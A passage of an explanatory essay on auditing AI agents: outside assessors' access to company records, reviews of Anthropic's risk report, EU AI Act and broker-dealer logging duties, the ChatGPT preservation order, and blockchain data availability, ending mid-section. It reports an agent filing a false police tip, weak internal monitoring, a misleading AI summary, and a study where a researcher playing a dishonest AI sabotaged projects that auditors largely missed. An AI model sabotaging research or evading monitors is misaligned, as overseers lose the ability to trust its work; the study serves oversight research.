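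Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning text. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. None of the companies could veto the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

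A company could also quietly withdraw at any point before it approved information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the exercise and some of its own judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment.

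An assessor with access to a model can test what an agent is able to do, but needs transcripts to find out what a company's agents actually did. In October 2026, METR published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI. In it, METR asks for internal transcripts, including those from training; checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development; and the capacity to read what the companies hand over. With a checkpoint, an assessor can put new questions to the model as it was when the copy was saved. The Hugging Face investigators could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved.

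*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, explains why assessors want to see earlier stages of development. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, though the company may have been using the model internally long before then. Much also depends on procedures that testing the model alone doesn't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

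Auditors who are allowed to attack a company's safeguards can find problems that a description of the safeguards does not reveal. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

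Anthropic has since gone beyond the terms of the risk report. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will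 look at training, testing and internal use for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Rules limit what the six can see, but they may explain those limits publicly.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risks from its own models, including misalignment, which is a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, partly because its monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the damage.

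Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They did so before the arrangement with the six embedded staff, and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented.

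Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public now knows from the review that these examples exist, but still can't examine them.

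Although the reviewers had more access, they were similarly limited. They saw the examples Anthropic had included in its internal report, but had no transcripts from which to work out how often the monitoring had failed.

METR had the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for another review, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different parts of the report, so comparing them can't show how much the additional data mattered.

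### A false tip to the police

Most people affected by an agent have no agreement with its developer. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

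The tip had been marked as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip itself gave the police one accurate record of what the agent did, but Anthropic held the records of the run that produced it. Without a statutory right to those records, the police could only ask for them, and they would first have had to know that an AI model sent the tip and which company was running it. A supplier in a dispute over an order is better off because it knows whose agent it dealt with.

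Anthropic had all the access to its own records that an outside auditor could ask for, but detection and reporting still took two months. Giving an auditor the same records would have helped the police only if the auditor had looked at the right run and been allowed to report it to them.

### The case against wide access

Transcripts from training can reveal which tasks a developer uses, how it scores them and what has failed, which a competitor could otherwise learn only through expensive experiments. The leading assessors work with several rival developers, as METR did for its risk report, and their staff may later take jobs with one of them, still knowing what they read. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to have deep access, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

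Another objection to giving auditors access is that it can expose the personal data of people outside the company. An agent that manages email reads messages from people who never agreed to have an agent or an auditor read them. Deleting names doesn't always protect these people, since the details of a message about an illness or a dismissal may identify its writer. A more complete transcript is more useful to an auditor, but it also reveals more about them.

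Wide access can also create security risks. A full transcript of an agent that broke into a company may contain a working method of attack and passwords that are still valid. Access to a model's internals could help someone steal the model or tamper with it. Every extra copy gives attackers another target, and an assessor that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive one. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

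The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing on a single incident. A comparable audit could cost a small firm more than it saves by using an agent that only summarises documents and sends emails. A firm that expects outsiders to read its logs also has a reason to keep fewer of them.

These objections are strongest against handing over complete copies and weaker against giving a few people controlled access. Companies already give that kind of access to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

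### Reading on site, redaction statements and secure computation

Companies can let auditors read sensitive records without taking copies away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the audit team could see certain information on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Assessors can also add their own rules. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames for its unreleased models.

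Reading records on site protects them from leaks, but the company still runs the machines and usually the search tools. The auditor can't tell whether a search covered every run or whether someone edited a transcript before the visit. Nobody can repeat the analysis after the auditor has left. An auditor could take away a hash of each file to expose any later edits.

Redaction statements concern what gets published. In its November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. For an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions. In a second review of that report, METR (2026) identified five passages that it had seen but the public had not.

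Such a statement gives readers a reason to trust the published text, but they have to rely on the assessor's sense of what matters. In the Frontier Risk Report, companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not consider the removals important enough to mention individually. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgement. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, points out that AI companies do not usually make structured claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Two competent assessors could therefore read the same secret evidence and disagree, and the public could not tell which was right.

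Secure computation would let an auditor get an answer without reading the records. For the March emails, the auditor could write a program that counts external emails with no matching grant, and the firm would run it on the logs inside a protected part of a processor. The auditor would receive only the count and evidence from the hardware of which program had run.

The count would still leave out any email missing from the firm's logs. Running the harness itself in protected hardware would be stronger, because the auditor would then know which software wrote the log. The log would still omit any actions the agent took by a route the harness did not record. Ghanem and Al-Bander also have to assume that nobody has compromised the hardware.

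Brundage and colleagues also mention having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. This takes less work than building a special program for each question, and it can handle questions about reasoning or intent that are hard to answer with a count. But the auditor can't see what the summary omits. The Hugging Face investigators could recognise a misleading AI summary only because they had the transcript it was based on.

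### Looking for sabotage in complete records

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an auditor would find after overcoming all these obstacles and getting a complete, accurate record. A human researcher, playing the part of a dishonest AI system, first carried out ten new research projects honestly. The researcher then worked on the same questions again and produced twelve sabotaged versions, aiming to change the main conclusion.

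Twenty-five people with varying experience of AI research carried out 104 audits of the 22 projects. For each project, they had the final report, the code, the results and a log of file changes and terminal commands, but not the researcher's conversations with coding agents. They also received two AI-written audits, and could use AI assistants, rerun the code and run new experiments. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Each audit was limited to 90 minutes of active work.

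The auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. In a pair of audits, one of each kind, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion score 59% of the time (uncertainty range 37% to 77%), where guessing would give 50%. A score threshold that flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects also flagged 31% of the honest ones.

False alarms would be a much larger problem in practice, where sabotage is presumably rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged and the auditors performed as they did in the test, only about 1.6% of the projects the auditors judged more likely sabotaged than not would be sabotaged.

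Finding the method of sabotage was harder still. The researcher had used 33 methods, such as choosing a weak way to train a model so that an effect would not appear. Auditors fully identified the method in 17% of the cases they encountered and missed it completely in 74%. For 16 of the methods, no auditor identified even part of what the researcher had done. In one project with three serious flaws, four of the five auditors fully identified the same flaw, but none noticed the other two.

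More time might have helped, since 90 minutes is short for a project that could have taken up to two weeks. All the sabotage came from one skilled person who already knew the honest results, so the rates may not apply to other saboteurs. These auditors also had to decide whether a poor experimental choice was deliberate, which is harder than checking whether an email had a grant, where a rule determines what counts as a violation.

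AI auditors received the same materials as the human auditors, except for the AI-written audits, and could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the methods and GPT-6 Astra 26%. Human auditors fully identified 17%, averaged in the same way. The best models probably did better than the humans, but the study is too small to be sure.

Auditors will need such models to read records of this length, and using more copies of the same model adds less than it might seem. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often a fault escapes both an agent and an AI auditor. If each misses a proportion p of the faults, and ρ measures how strongly their mistakes coincide, then:

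```
both miss  =  p² + ρ × p × (1 - p)

p = 20%, ρ = 0      4%
p = 20%, ρ = 0.5   12%
p = 20%, ρ = 1     20%
```

In the last case, the auditor catches nothing that the agent missed. The same reasoning applies to a panel of AI auditors. If ρ is 0.5 between each pair, ten auditors provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

Different kinds of auditor can compensate for one another to some extent. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two methods of sabotage that no human had noticed even in part. Pooling every human audit of each project also raised the score from 21.9% for the average human audit to 47.0%, with half credit for partial answers. The pooled score assumes that someone could pick out the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

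## Legal duties to record, keep and hand over

METR and Transluce could read company records because the companies agreed to it. Regulators and courts can sometimes compel a firm to show its records, but only if the firm still has them. This involves four legal duties that people often run together:

- creating a record
- keeping it for a set time
- handing it over to an authority or a claimant
- preserving it once a dispute begins, even if the firm would normally delete it.

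Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications and deletes log entries after 30 days. On 1 March the agent rejects an applicant, and the harness logs the application and the agent's score and reason. In May the applicant complains that the agent marked her down for her age, and the regulator asks for the log. The company made a full and accurate record but can't hand it over, because it deleted the entries at the end of March.

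If the law required the company to keep entries for six months, this one would survive until 1 September. The company could still refuse to give it to the regulator unless the regulator had the legal power to demand it. If the applicant sued in August, the company would delete the main evidence on 1 September unless a duty to preserve it overrode the routine deletion schedule.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and when

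The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and parts of policing. An AI system can fall into the second if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, and that needs an outside safety assessment. The agent that screens job applicants is in the first group. An agent that buys office supplies or emails documents to a lawyer would normally be in neither, so the Act would not require its operator to keep a log.

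These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its preamble cites delays in preparing the technical standards firms need in order to comply. The regulation did not change the wording of the main logging articles.

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Operators of agents may replace the model every few months, and the amended article does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

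Under the amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements, including one to keep logs, into machinery law. The Commission can also limit how the logging and access articles apply to other Annex I products if the safety laws for those products give equivalent protection.

### Articles 12, 19, 26 and 21

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If the company bought its hiring agent from a software firm, the software firm is the provider and the company is the deployer.

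According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

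Article 12 concerns what the system can do, and no article expressly requires the deployer to switch logging on. That duty may follow indirectly, because deployers must follow the instructions for use. Where relevant, those instructions must explain how to collect and store the logs, according to the Act's original text as reproduced in AGORA, a collection of AI laws.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds an exception where other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Three years after a rejection, a regulator could therefore still read how the hiring agent was supposed to work, but might find no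 record of what it did with a particular application.

Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs after a reasoned request, but only if the logs are under the provider's control (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 21*). Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities but doesn't mention access to logs. However, authorities can also use their general powers to demand data from firms.

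The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would normally include OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Under the amended Act, its officials can enter a firm's premises in the EU, examine its data and take copies. A firm that gives incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine, and one that refuses an inspection ordered by a formal decision faces daily penalties.

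The AI Office can also order a firm to retain any data needed to assess compliance. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to preserve records in a dispute. Under a separate article, after a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. That article doesn't mention the system's logs.

### What the Act leaves open

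Article 12 does not specify a format for logs. One firm's log of a rejected application might contain the application, the model's full output and the version of every component, while another's might contain only an applicant number, a score and a time. A regulator could argue that the shorter log does not make the system traceable enough for its purpose, as Article 12 requires, but the firm that kept it had no list of required fields to check in advance. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 12, which may narrow disagreement over what a log must contain.

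Broad wording lets the same article cover a hiring agent, a medical scanner and an exam marker, whereas a fixed list of fields could soon be out of date. But it also makes it hard to tell whether a log is good enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check something. This is a sensible reason to record more, though Article 12 does not clearly require it.

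The Act also doesn't specify how a firm should show that its log is complete. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't identify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. The article doesn't require an independent record either, so a regulator with full access to the hiring agent's log might have nothing to check it against.

The phrase "under their control" could leave another gap. The customer may be the only party with logs when the provider's software runs on the customer's computers, and the provider may be the only one when the customer uses the provider's website. It is less clear who must keep the logs when they are held by a third firm that hosts the agent for both.

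People affected by a system have no right under the Act to its logs. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them, so the rejected applicant would know that one was used. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and of the main elements of those decisions. The company writes that explanation, and the applicant cannot check it against the log. She can complain to a regulator. A public body that enforces equality law can also obtain documents through the regulator, which must request them from the company where necessary.

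Other laws help some claimants. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the applicant can ask for a copy of her own personal data, which may include log entries about her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence to an injured person with a plausible claim, and can presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. Neither law would help a company that supplied goods for a $900 order and never got paid. It would have to rely on its contract or on the disclosure rules of the court where it sues.

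### What the technical drafts would standardise

Two bodies are drafting documents that could fill some of these gaps. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, is working on AIMS, the draft standard for agent identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published drafts on documenting and evaluating AI.

AIMS comes closest to a standard for agent logs. Zhao reports that it requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, so that someone can later reconstruct what an agent did and with what authority. Common fields would help an investigator match an agent's log with an authorization server's, although these fields need not include an email's recipient. AIMS also lets each operator choose its own policy and its own test of compliance, so two firms could both follow the draft even if one required approval for every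 email and the other required none.

NIST's draft AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. For the hiring agent, it would cover the model but not the harness, the tools or the step where a manager approves a rejection. NIST's other draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluation, not logs, and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies for the property they are meant to measure.

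None of these drafts creates a legal duty. The word "MUST" in AIMS sets a condition for software that implements the draft, and nobody has to implement it. A customer could still write the draft into a contract, and a court might treat a finished standard as evidence of good practice. Following an IETF or NIST draft does not give a firm the presumption of compliance that the AI Act grants for following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and the EU lists in its Official Journal.

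### Broker-dealers and their records

The AI Act lets financial firms keep their AI logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Financial recordkeeping rules can be much stricter than the Act's. In the United States, broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, must follow two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. Rule 17a-3 lists the records they must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets out how long and in what form they must keep them.

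For each customer order, for example, the firm must record the terms, the account, the time it received the order and who entered it, even if the order is never carried out. It must keep that record for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and keep ledgers for six years. An electronic archive must either prevent anyone from changing or erasing a record, or keep an audit trail from which the original can be recreated. The firm must also name a senior officer or an outside company that commits to supplying the records if the regulator asks.

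| Duty | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US broker-dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The system must be able to log relevant events | The firm must make specified records, such as one for each order |
| Keep | At least six months | Three or six years for most records |
| Hand over | To authorities, after a reasoned request | Promptly to the SEC, with a named person or company able to supply them |
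| Preserve in a dispute | The AI Office can order it for systems it supervises | General rules on evidence in lawsuits |

Examiners can also compare the firm's records with those held by others. The exchange and the clearing house record a trade, and the customer receives a confirmation. Staff messages have no such outside record, and firms have often failed to keep their own. Since 2021 the SEC has imposed penalties of more than $2 billion on firms whose employees discussed business in private texts and messaging apps.

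The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers under the SEC, treats its rules as technologically neutral. Its *GenAI* page states that they apply when firms use generative AI, including the rules on recordkeeping and supervision. If an agent places a customer's order, the firm still needs a record of the order. But Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reported in July that neither FINRA nor the SEC had stated whether a prompt or its output is itself a record that firms must keep. The same article cites a survey in which 51% of banks were piloting AI agents.

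Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a hypothetical compliance officer who asks ChatGPT to draft a procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the answers. FINRA's enforcement staff then accuse the firm of failing to keep records. The firm may have archived the finished procedure, but an examiner would need the conversation to see how much thought the officer gave it.

FINRA's oversight report for 2026 added to the uncertainty. The monitoring practices it describes include logging prompts and outputs and tracking model versions (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some commentators took this as a new recordkeeping duty, but Archive Intel, a compliance vendor, traced the idea to a single sentence that only suggests practices firms "may want to consider". In January, FINRA was still asking firms how they use agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member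 firms' feedback* (2026).

Lawyers and compliance executives quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) say that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Firms therefore can't safely wait for more clarity. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, regard customer chatbots as the clearest case, because a firm's exchanges with the public count as communications. Internal agents and drafts are harder to classify. A draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be a record, but output that shows how a compliance check was done may well be. Some firms keep internal AI conversations for longer than usual in their ordinary office software rather than in the protected archive. A regulator could then read them, but would have less assurance that nobody had changed them.

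The broker-dealer rules protect specified records well but may not cover the tool calls and reasoning that led to an order. The AI Act does cover the system's own log, but it sets few requirements for what the log must contain and lets firms delete it after six months.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In American lawsuits, a party must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect litigation. A supplier's letter disputing an agent's order and threatening to sue can therefore trigger the operator's duty. If the operator then loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to save them, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The most severe sanctions, such as telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the operator, require proof that the operator meant to deprive the other side of the records.

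This duty can extend to logs that users have asked a company to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that the system reproduced their articles, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

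The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and many business customers. OpenAI objected that complying would break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. One user asked to intervene and described the order as a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected that description, reasoning that the order only required a private company to retain data for a lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

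The order lasted less than five months. In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement under which OpenAI could resume normal deletion of most conversations from 26 September onwards. The company still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and continue saving conversations from some accounts the publishers had identified.

The dispute then moved from preserving records to handing them over. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. The publishers wanted all of it, partly because conversations that did not reproduce articles were also evidence of how people used ChatGPT. Stein upheld the November order in January 2026. The sample dated from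 December 2022 to November 2024, so it did not include conversations that users had tried to delete while the preservation order was in force.

The case is partly encouraging for people who want to audit agents, because a court can stop a company from deleting its records and can refuse to let it choose which ones the other side sees. But large publishers had to litigate for nearly two years to get the sample, and a supplier with a $900 claim could not afford to do that.

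### Retention against data protection

The users' objection has a legal basis in Europe. The GDPR requires firms to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The hiring agent's log, for example, contains applicants' CVs, which are full of personal data.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a legal duty requires a firm to keep the data. The amended Act also states that, apart from two specific exceptions, it does not affect the GDPR. A workable reading is that a firm keeps the log for six months, while the GDPR limits what data the log can contain and how much longer the firm can keep it. But an operator whose agent is not high-risk has no logging duty under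 the Act, so it needs another justification for keeping the log.

The best argument for long retention is that nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. A job applicant may suspect discrimination only after several people with similar CVs compare their results, perhaps a year later. By then, the company may have deleted the only detailed evidence of its decision. Deleting records to protect people's privacy may therefore deprive those same people of evidence they need. Short retention also gives operators a reason to delay answering complaints.

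But almost every stored conversation belongs to someone who will never be in a dispute. Keeping it exposes that person to data theft, misuse by staff and lawsuits between other parties. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and may be less candid if they know that deletion does not work. The ChatGPT case strengthens this argument, because users who had deleted their conversations could neither prevent OpenAI from keeping them nor take part in the case. Whether a firm can keep its promise to delete data depends on what a court later orders.

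Some services avoid the problem by storing nothing. OpenAI offers certain business customers zero data retention, under which it does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. The preservation order did not apply to these customers. Zero retention protects confidential data well but also removes evidence. For example, Dai and colleagues could not have checked their outside log against the model provider's copies under such an arrangement.

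Firms can reduce the conflict by keeping some parts of a record longer than others. For the $900 order, the purchasing agent's operator might keep the supplier, amount, time and approval for three years, but delete the full transcript after 30 days. Most payment disputes would need only the short entry. A dispute about why the agent placed the order would need the transcript, so a complaint within those 30 days should stop its deletion.

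Limits on who can read a record also help. Under the AI Act, authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and they must protect trade secrets and delete the data when they no longer need it. A court can order disclosure of a sample with names removed, as Wang did.

The operator could also keep a commitment to the transcript after deleting the text. If the user had saved a copy of the transcript and the commitment's secret random number, a court could check the copy against the commitment two years later. If nobody had saved a copy, the commitment would show only that a transcript had once existed.

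## The data availability problem in blockchains

On a blockchain, many computers receive only a commitment to each new batch of data, because they don't have the capacity to download the data itself. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) describes how these computers could check that the whole batch had been published by downloading only a few kilobytes.

### Blocks, full nodes and light clients

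In a blockchain, a block producer collects recent transactions into a block and sends it to the network. Each block consists of a list of transactions and a short header. The header contains a Merkle root of the transactions and the hash of the previous header, which links the blocks into a chain. In Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments, the header also contains a Merkle root of the state, meaning every account's current balance and stored data.

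A full node is a computer that downloads every block and checks every transaction against the rules, such as the rule that nobody can spend coins they don't have. A light client, such as a wallet on a phone, downloads only the headers. In the design by Al-Bassam and colleagues, the header of a 1-megabyte block takes 128 bytes, or about 4 kilobytes with the extra hashes needed for sampling. If the phone's owner is expecting a payment, a full node can send the client the transaction with a Merkle proof that it is in the block.

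The Merkle proof doesn't show that the payment is valid, so light clients normally assume that most block producers are honest. A dishonest majority can censor, reverse or reorder transactions, and full nodes can't prevent that. But it can't make full nodes accept a payment of coins that don't exist, because they check each payment themselves, whereas light clients would accept it.

### Fraud proofs

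Suppose a block contains 1,000 transactions, and the 412th pays Bob 50 coins from an account that holds 10. A full node detects the invalid payment. It could alert the light clients, but they have no reason to trust the alert and can't check the whole block. A fraud proof gives them only the part of the block they need to verify that the payment is invalid.

Such proofs require the producer to include a new state root in the block's data after every few transactions. The full node sends the light client the stretch of transactions that contains the faulty one, the state roots before and after it, and Merkle proofs of the balances involved. The light client applies the transactions to those balances. If a transaction breaks the rules, or the result doesn't match the producer's state root, the client permanently rejects the block.

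Al-Bassam and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a laptop. With a state root after every ten transactions, a fraud proof for a 1-megabyte block was about 14 kilobytes. The full node needed about a second to check the block and build the proof, and the light client verified it in 1.5 milliseconds. The client doesn't have to trust the sender, because a bogus proof fails the check. Light clients therefore need only one honest full node, rather than an honest majority, to keep out invalid transactions.

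### A header without its data

A full node can't prove that a block is invalid without the faulty transaction, so a dishonest producer can publish the block's header and withhold the data. Full nodes ignore the block because they can't download it, but light clients download only the header, which looks ordinary, and accept it.

The producer only has to withhold the few hundred bytes that contain the bad transaction. It can release them much later, after other people have made payments that depend on the block. The network then discovers that the block was invalid and has to undo those payments too.

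Users need a block's data even if the producer proves that the block is valid. A ZK-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation is correct, can show that every transaction in a block obeys the rules without revealing the transactions. But without the data, users can't work out the new state of the ledger and so can't prove what their own accounts contain. Al-Bassam and colleagues point out that a valid block with missing data could make some accounts permanently inaccessible. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, adds in *Why sharding is great* (2021) that an attacker could withhold one user's account data and demand a ransom for it.

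### Why the network can't tell who is at fault

Full nodes could still raise an alarm when they can't download a block. The trouble is that the producer can respond by publishing the missing data. Buterin compares two histories:

| Time | Dishonest producer, true alarm | Honest producer, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The producer publishes all but one piece | The producer publishes every piece |
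| 12:01 | A full node reports the missing piece | A full node reports a missing piece |
| 12:02 | The producer publishes the missing piece | Nothing changes |
| 12:05 | An observer finds every piece, and an alarm | An observer finds every piece, and an alarm |

An observer who arrives at 12:05 can't tell which version of events happened, much as Zhao's auditor couldn't tell whether a third email had been sent. Only nodes that tried to download that piece at 12:01 observed whether it was available, and a large network may have few of them. Even if the piece was missing then, the producer may have been honest, and the data may have been lost on the way and turned up a minute later.

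The evidence that a transaction is invalid doesn't go away, so anyone can repeat the check a year later and get the same result. Polkadot Blockchain Academy's *Data Availability and Sharding* distinguishes incorrectness, which can be proven, from unavailability, which can't.

This makes it hard to set penalties. If the network paid a reward for each alarm that ended with all the data available, people could earn money by raising false ones. If it fined whoever raised such an alarm, a producer could make honest nodes lose money by releasing data late. If it did neither, false alarms would cost nothing, and an attacker could raise so many that light clients would have to download every block. In *Primer on data availability checks*, Feist (2019) concludes that the network can't punish either side, and that an alarm system would give attackers a way to overload the network.

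### Why a few random checks are not enough

Light clients therefore have to check for themselves whether a block's data is available. The obvious method is to request a few random pieces of each block and reject the block if any piece fails to arrive.

Suppose a 1-megabyte block consists of 4,096 pieces of 256 bytes. If half of the pieces are missing, a client that requests 30 will almost certainly notice, since the chance of all 30 arriving is about one in a billion. But a producer who wants to hide one bad transaction may only need to withhold one piece:

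```
chance that 30 different samples include the missing piece
    = 30 / 4,096
    = 0.7%
```

A client would have to request 4,056 pieces, nearly the whole block, to have a 99% chance of finding the gap. Adding more clients doesn't solve the problem either. If 1,000 clients each requested 30 pieces, about seven would find the gap. Those seven could reject the block, but they couldn't prove to the other 993 that anything was missing.

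### Erasure coding with two numbers

The remedy is an erasure code, which adds extra pieces to the data from which anyone can work out missing ones. A producer then can't hide even a small part of the data without withholding a lot of it.

Suppose the data is just two numbers, 3 and 5. Plot them as the heights of a line at positions 0 and 1, and extend the line to positions 2 and 3:

```
position      0    1    2    3
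height        3    5    7    9
             (data)    (extra)
```

Any two points determine a line, so any two of these four numbers are enough to recover the rest. Someone who has only the 7 and the 9 can see that the line rises by 2 at each step and work backwards to 5 and 3. A producer who wants to hide the 5 therefore has to withhold two of the other numbers as well.

Longer data works the same way, with a curve in place of the line. In this method, called a Reed-Solomon code, the producer takes n pieces of data, finds the polynomial of degree at most n − 1 that passes through all of them, and calculates n more points on it. Any n of the resulting 2n points are enough to recover the polynomial, and therefore the data. In practice the arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers, which stops the values from growing without limit.

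### The probability of detecting a gap

With this code, the 4,096 pieces become 8,192. To hide even one byte, the producer has to withhold at least 4,097 of them, which is just over half. Each sample a client takes then has less than an even chance of succeeding:

```
one sample succeeds            less than 1/2
all s samples succeed          less than (1/2)^s
client detects the gap         more than 1 - (1/2)^s
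```

With ten samples, a client has a more than 99.9% chance of detecting the gap, and with 30 its chance of missing it is below one in a billion. These figures assume the samples are independent. A client that never requests the same piece twice does slightly better, because each piece it receives lowers the share of available pieces among those it has not yet requested.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the block. A client would still take 30 samples from a 1-gigabyte block, although the pieces would be larger or their Merkle proofs longer.

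The formula gives the chance of catching a producer who has withheld too much data. The probability that a block is available once it has passed the test also depends on how often producers withhold data, which the formula does not include.

### When the producer encodes the data wrongly

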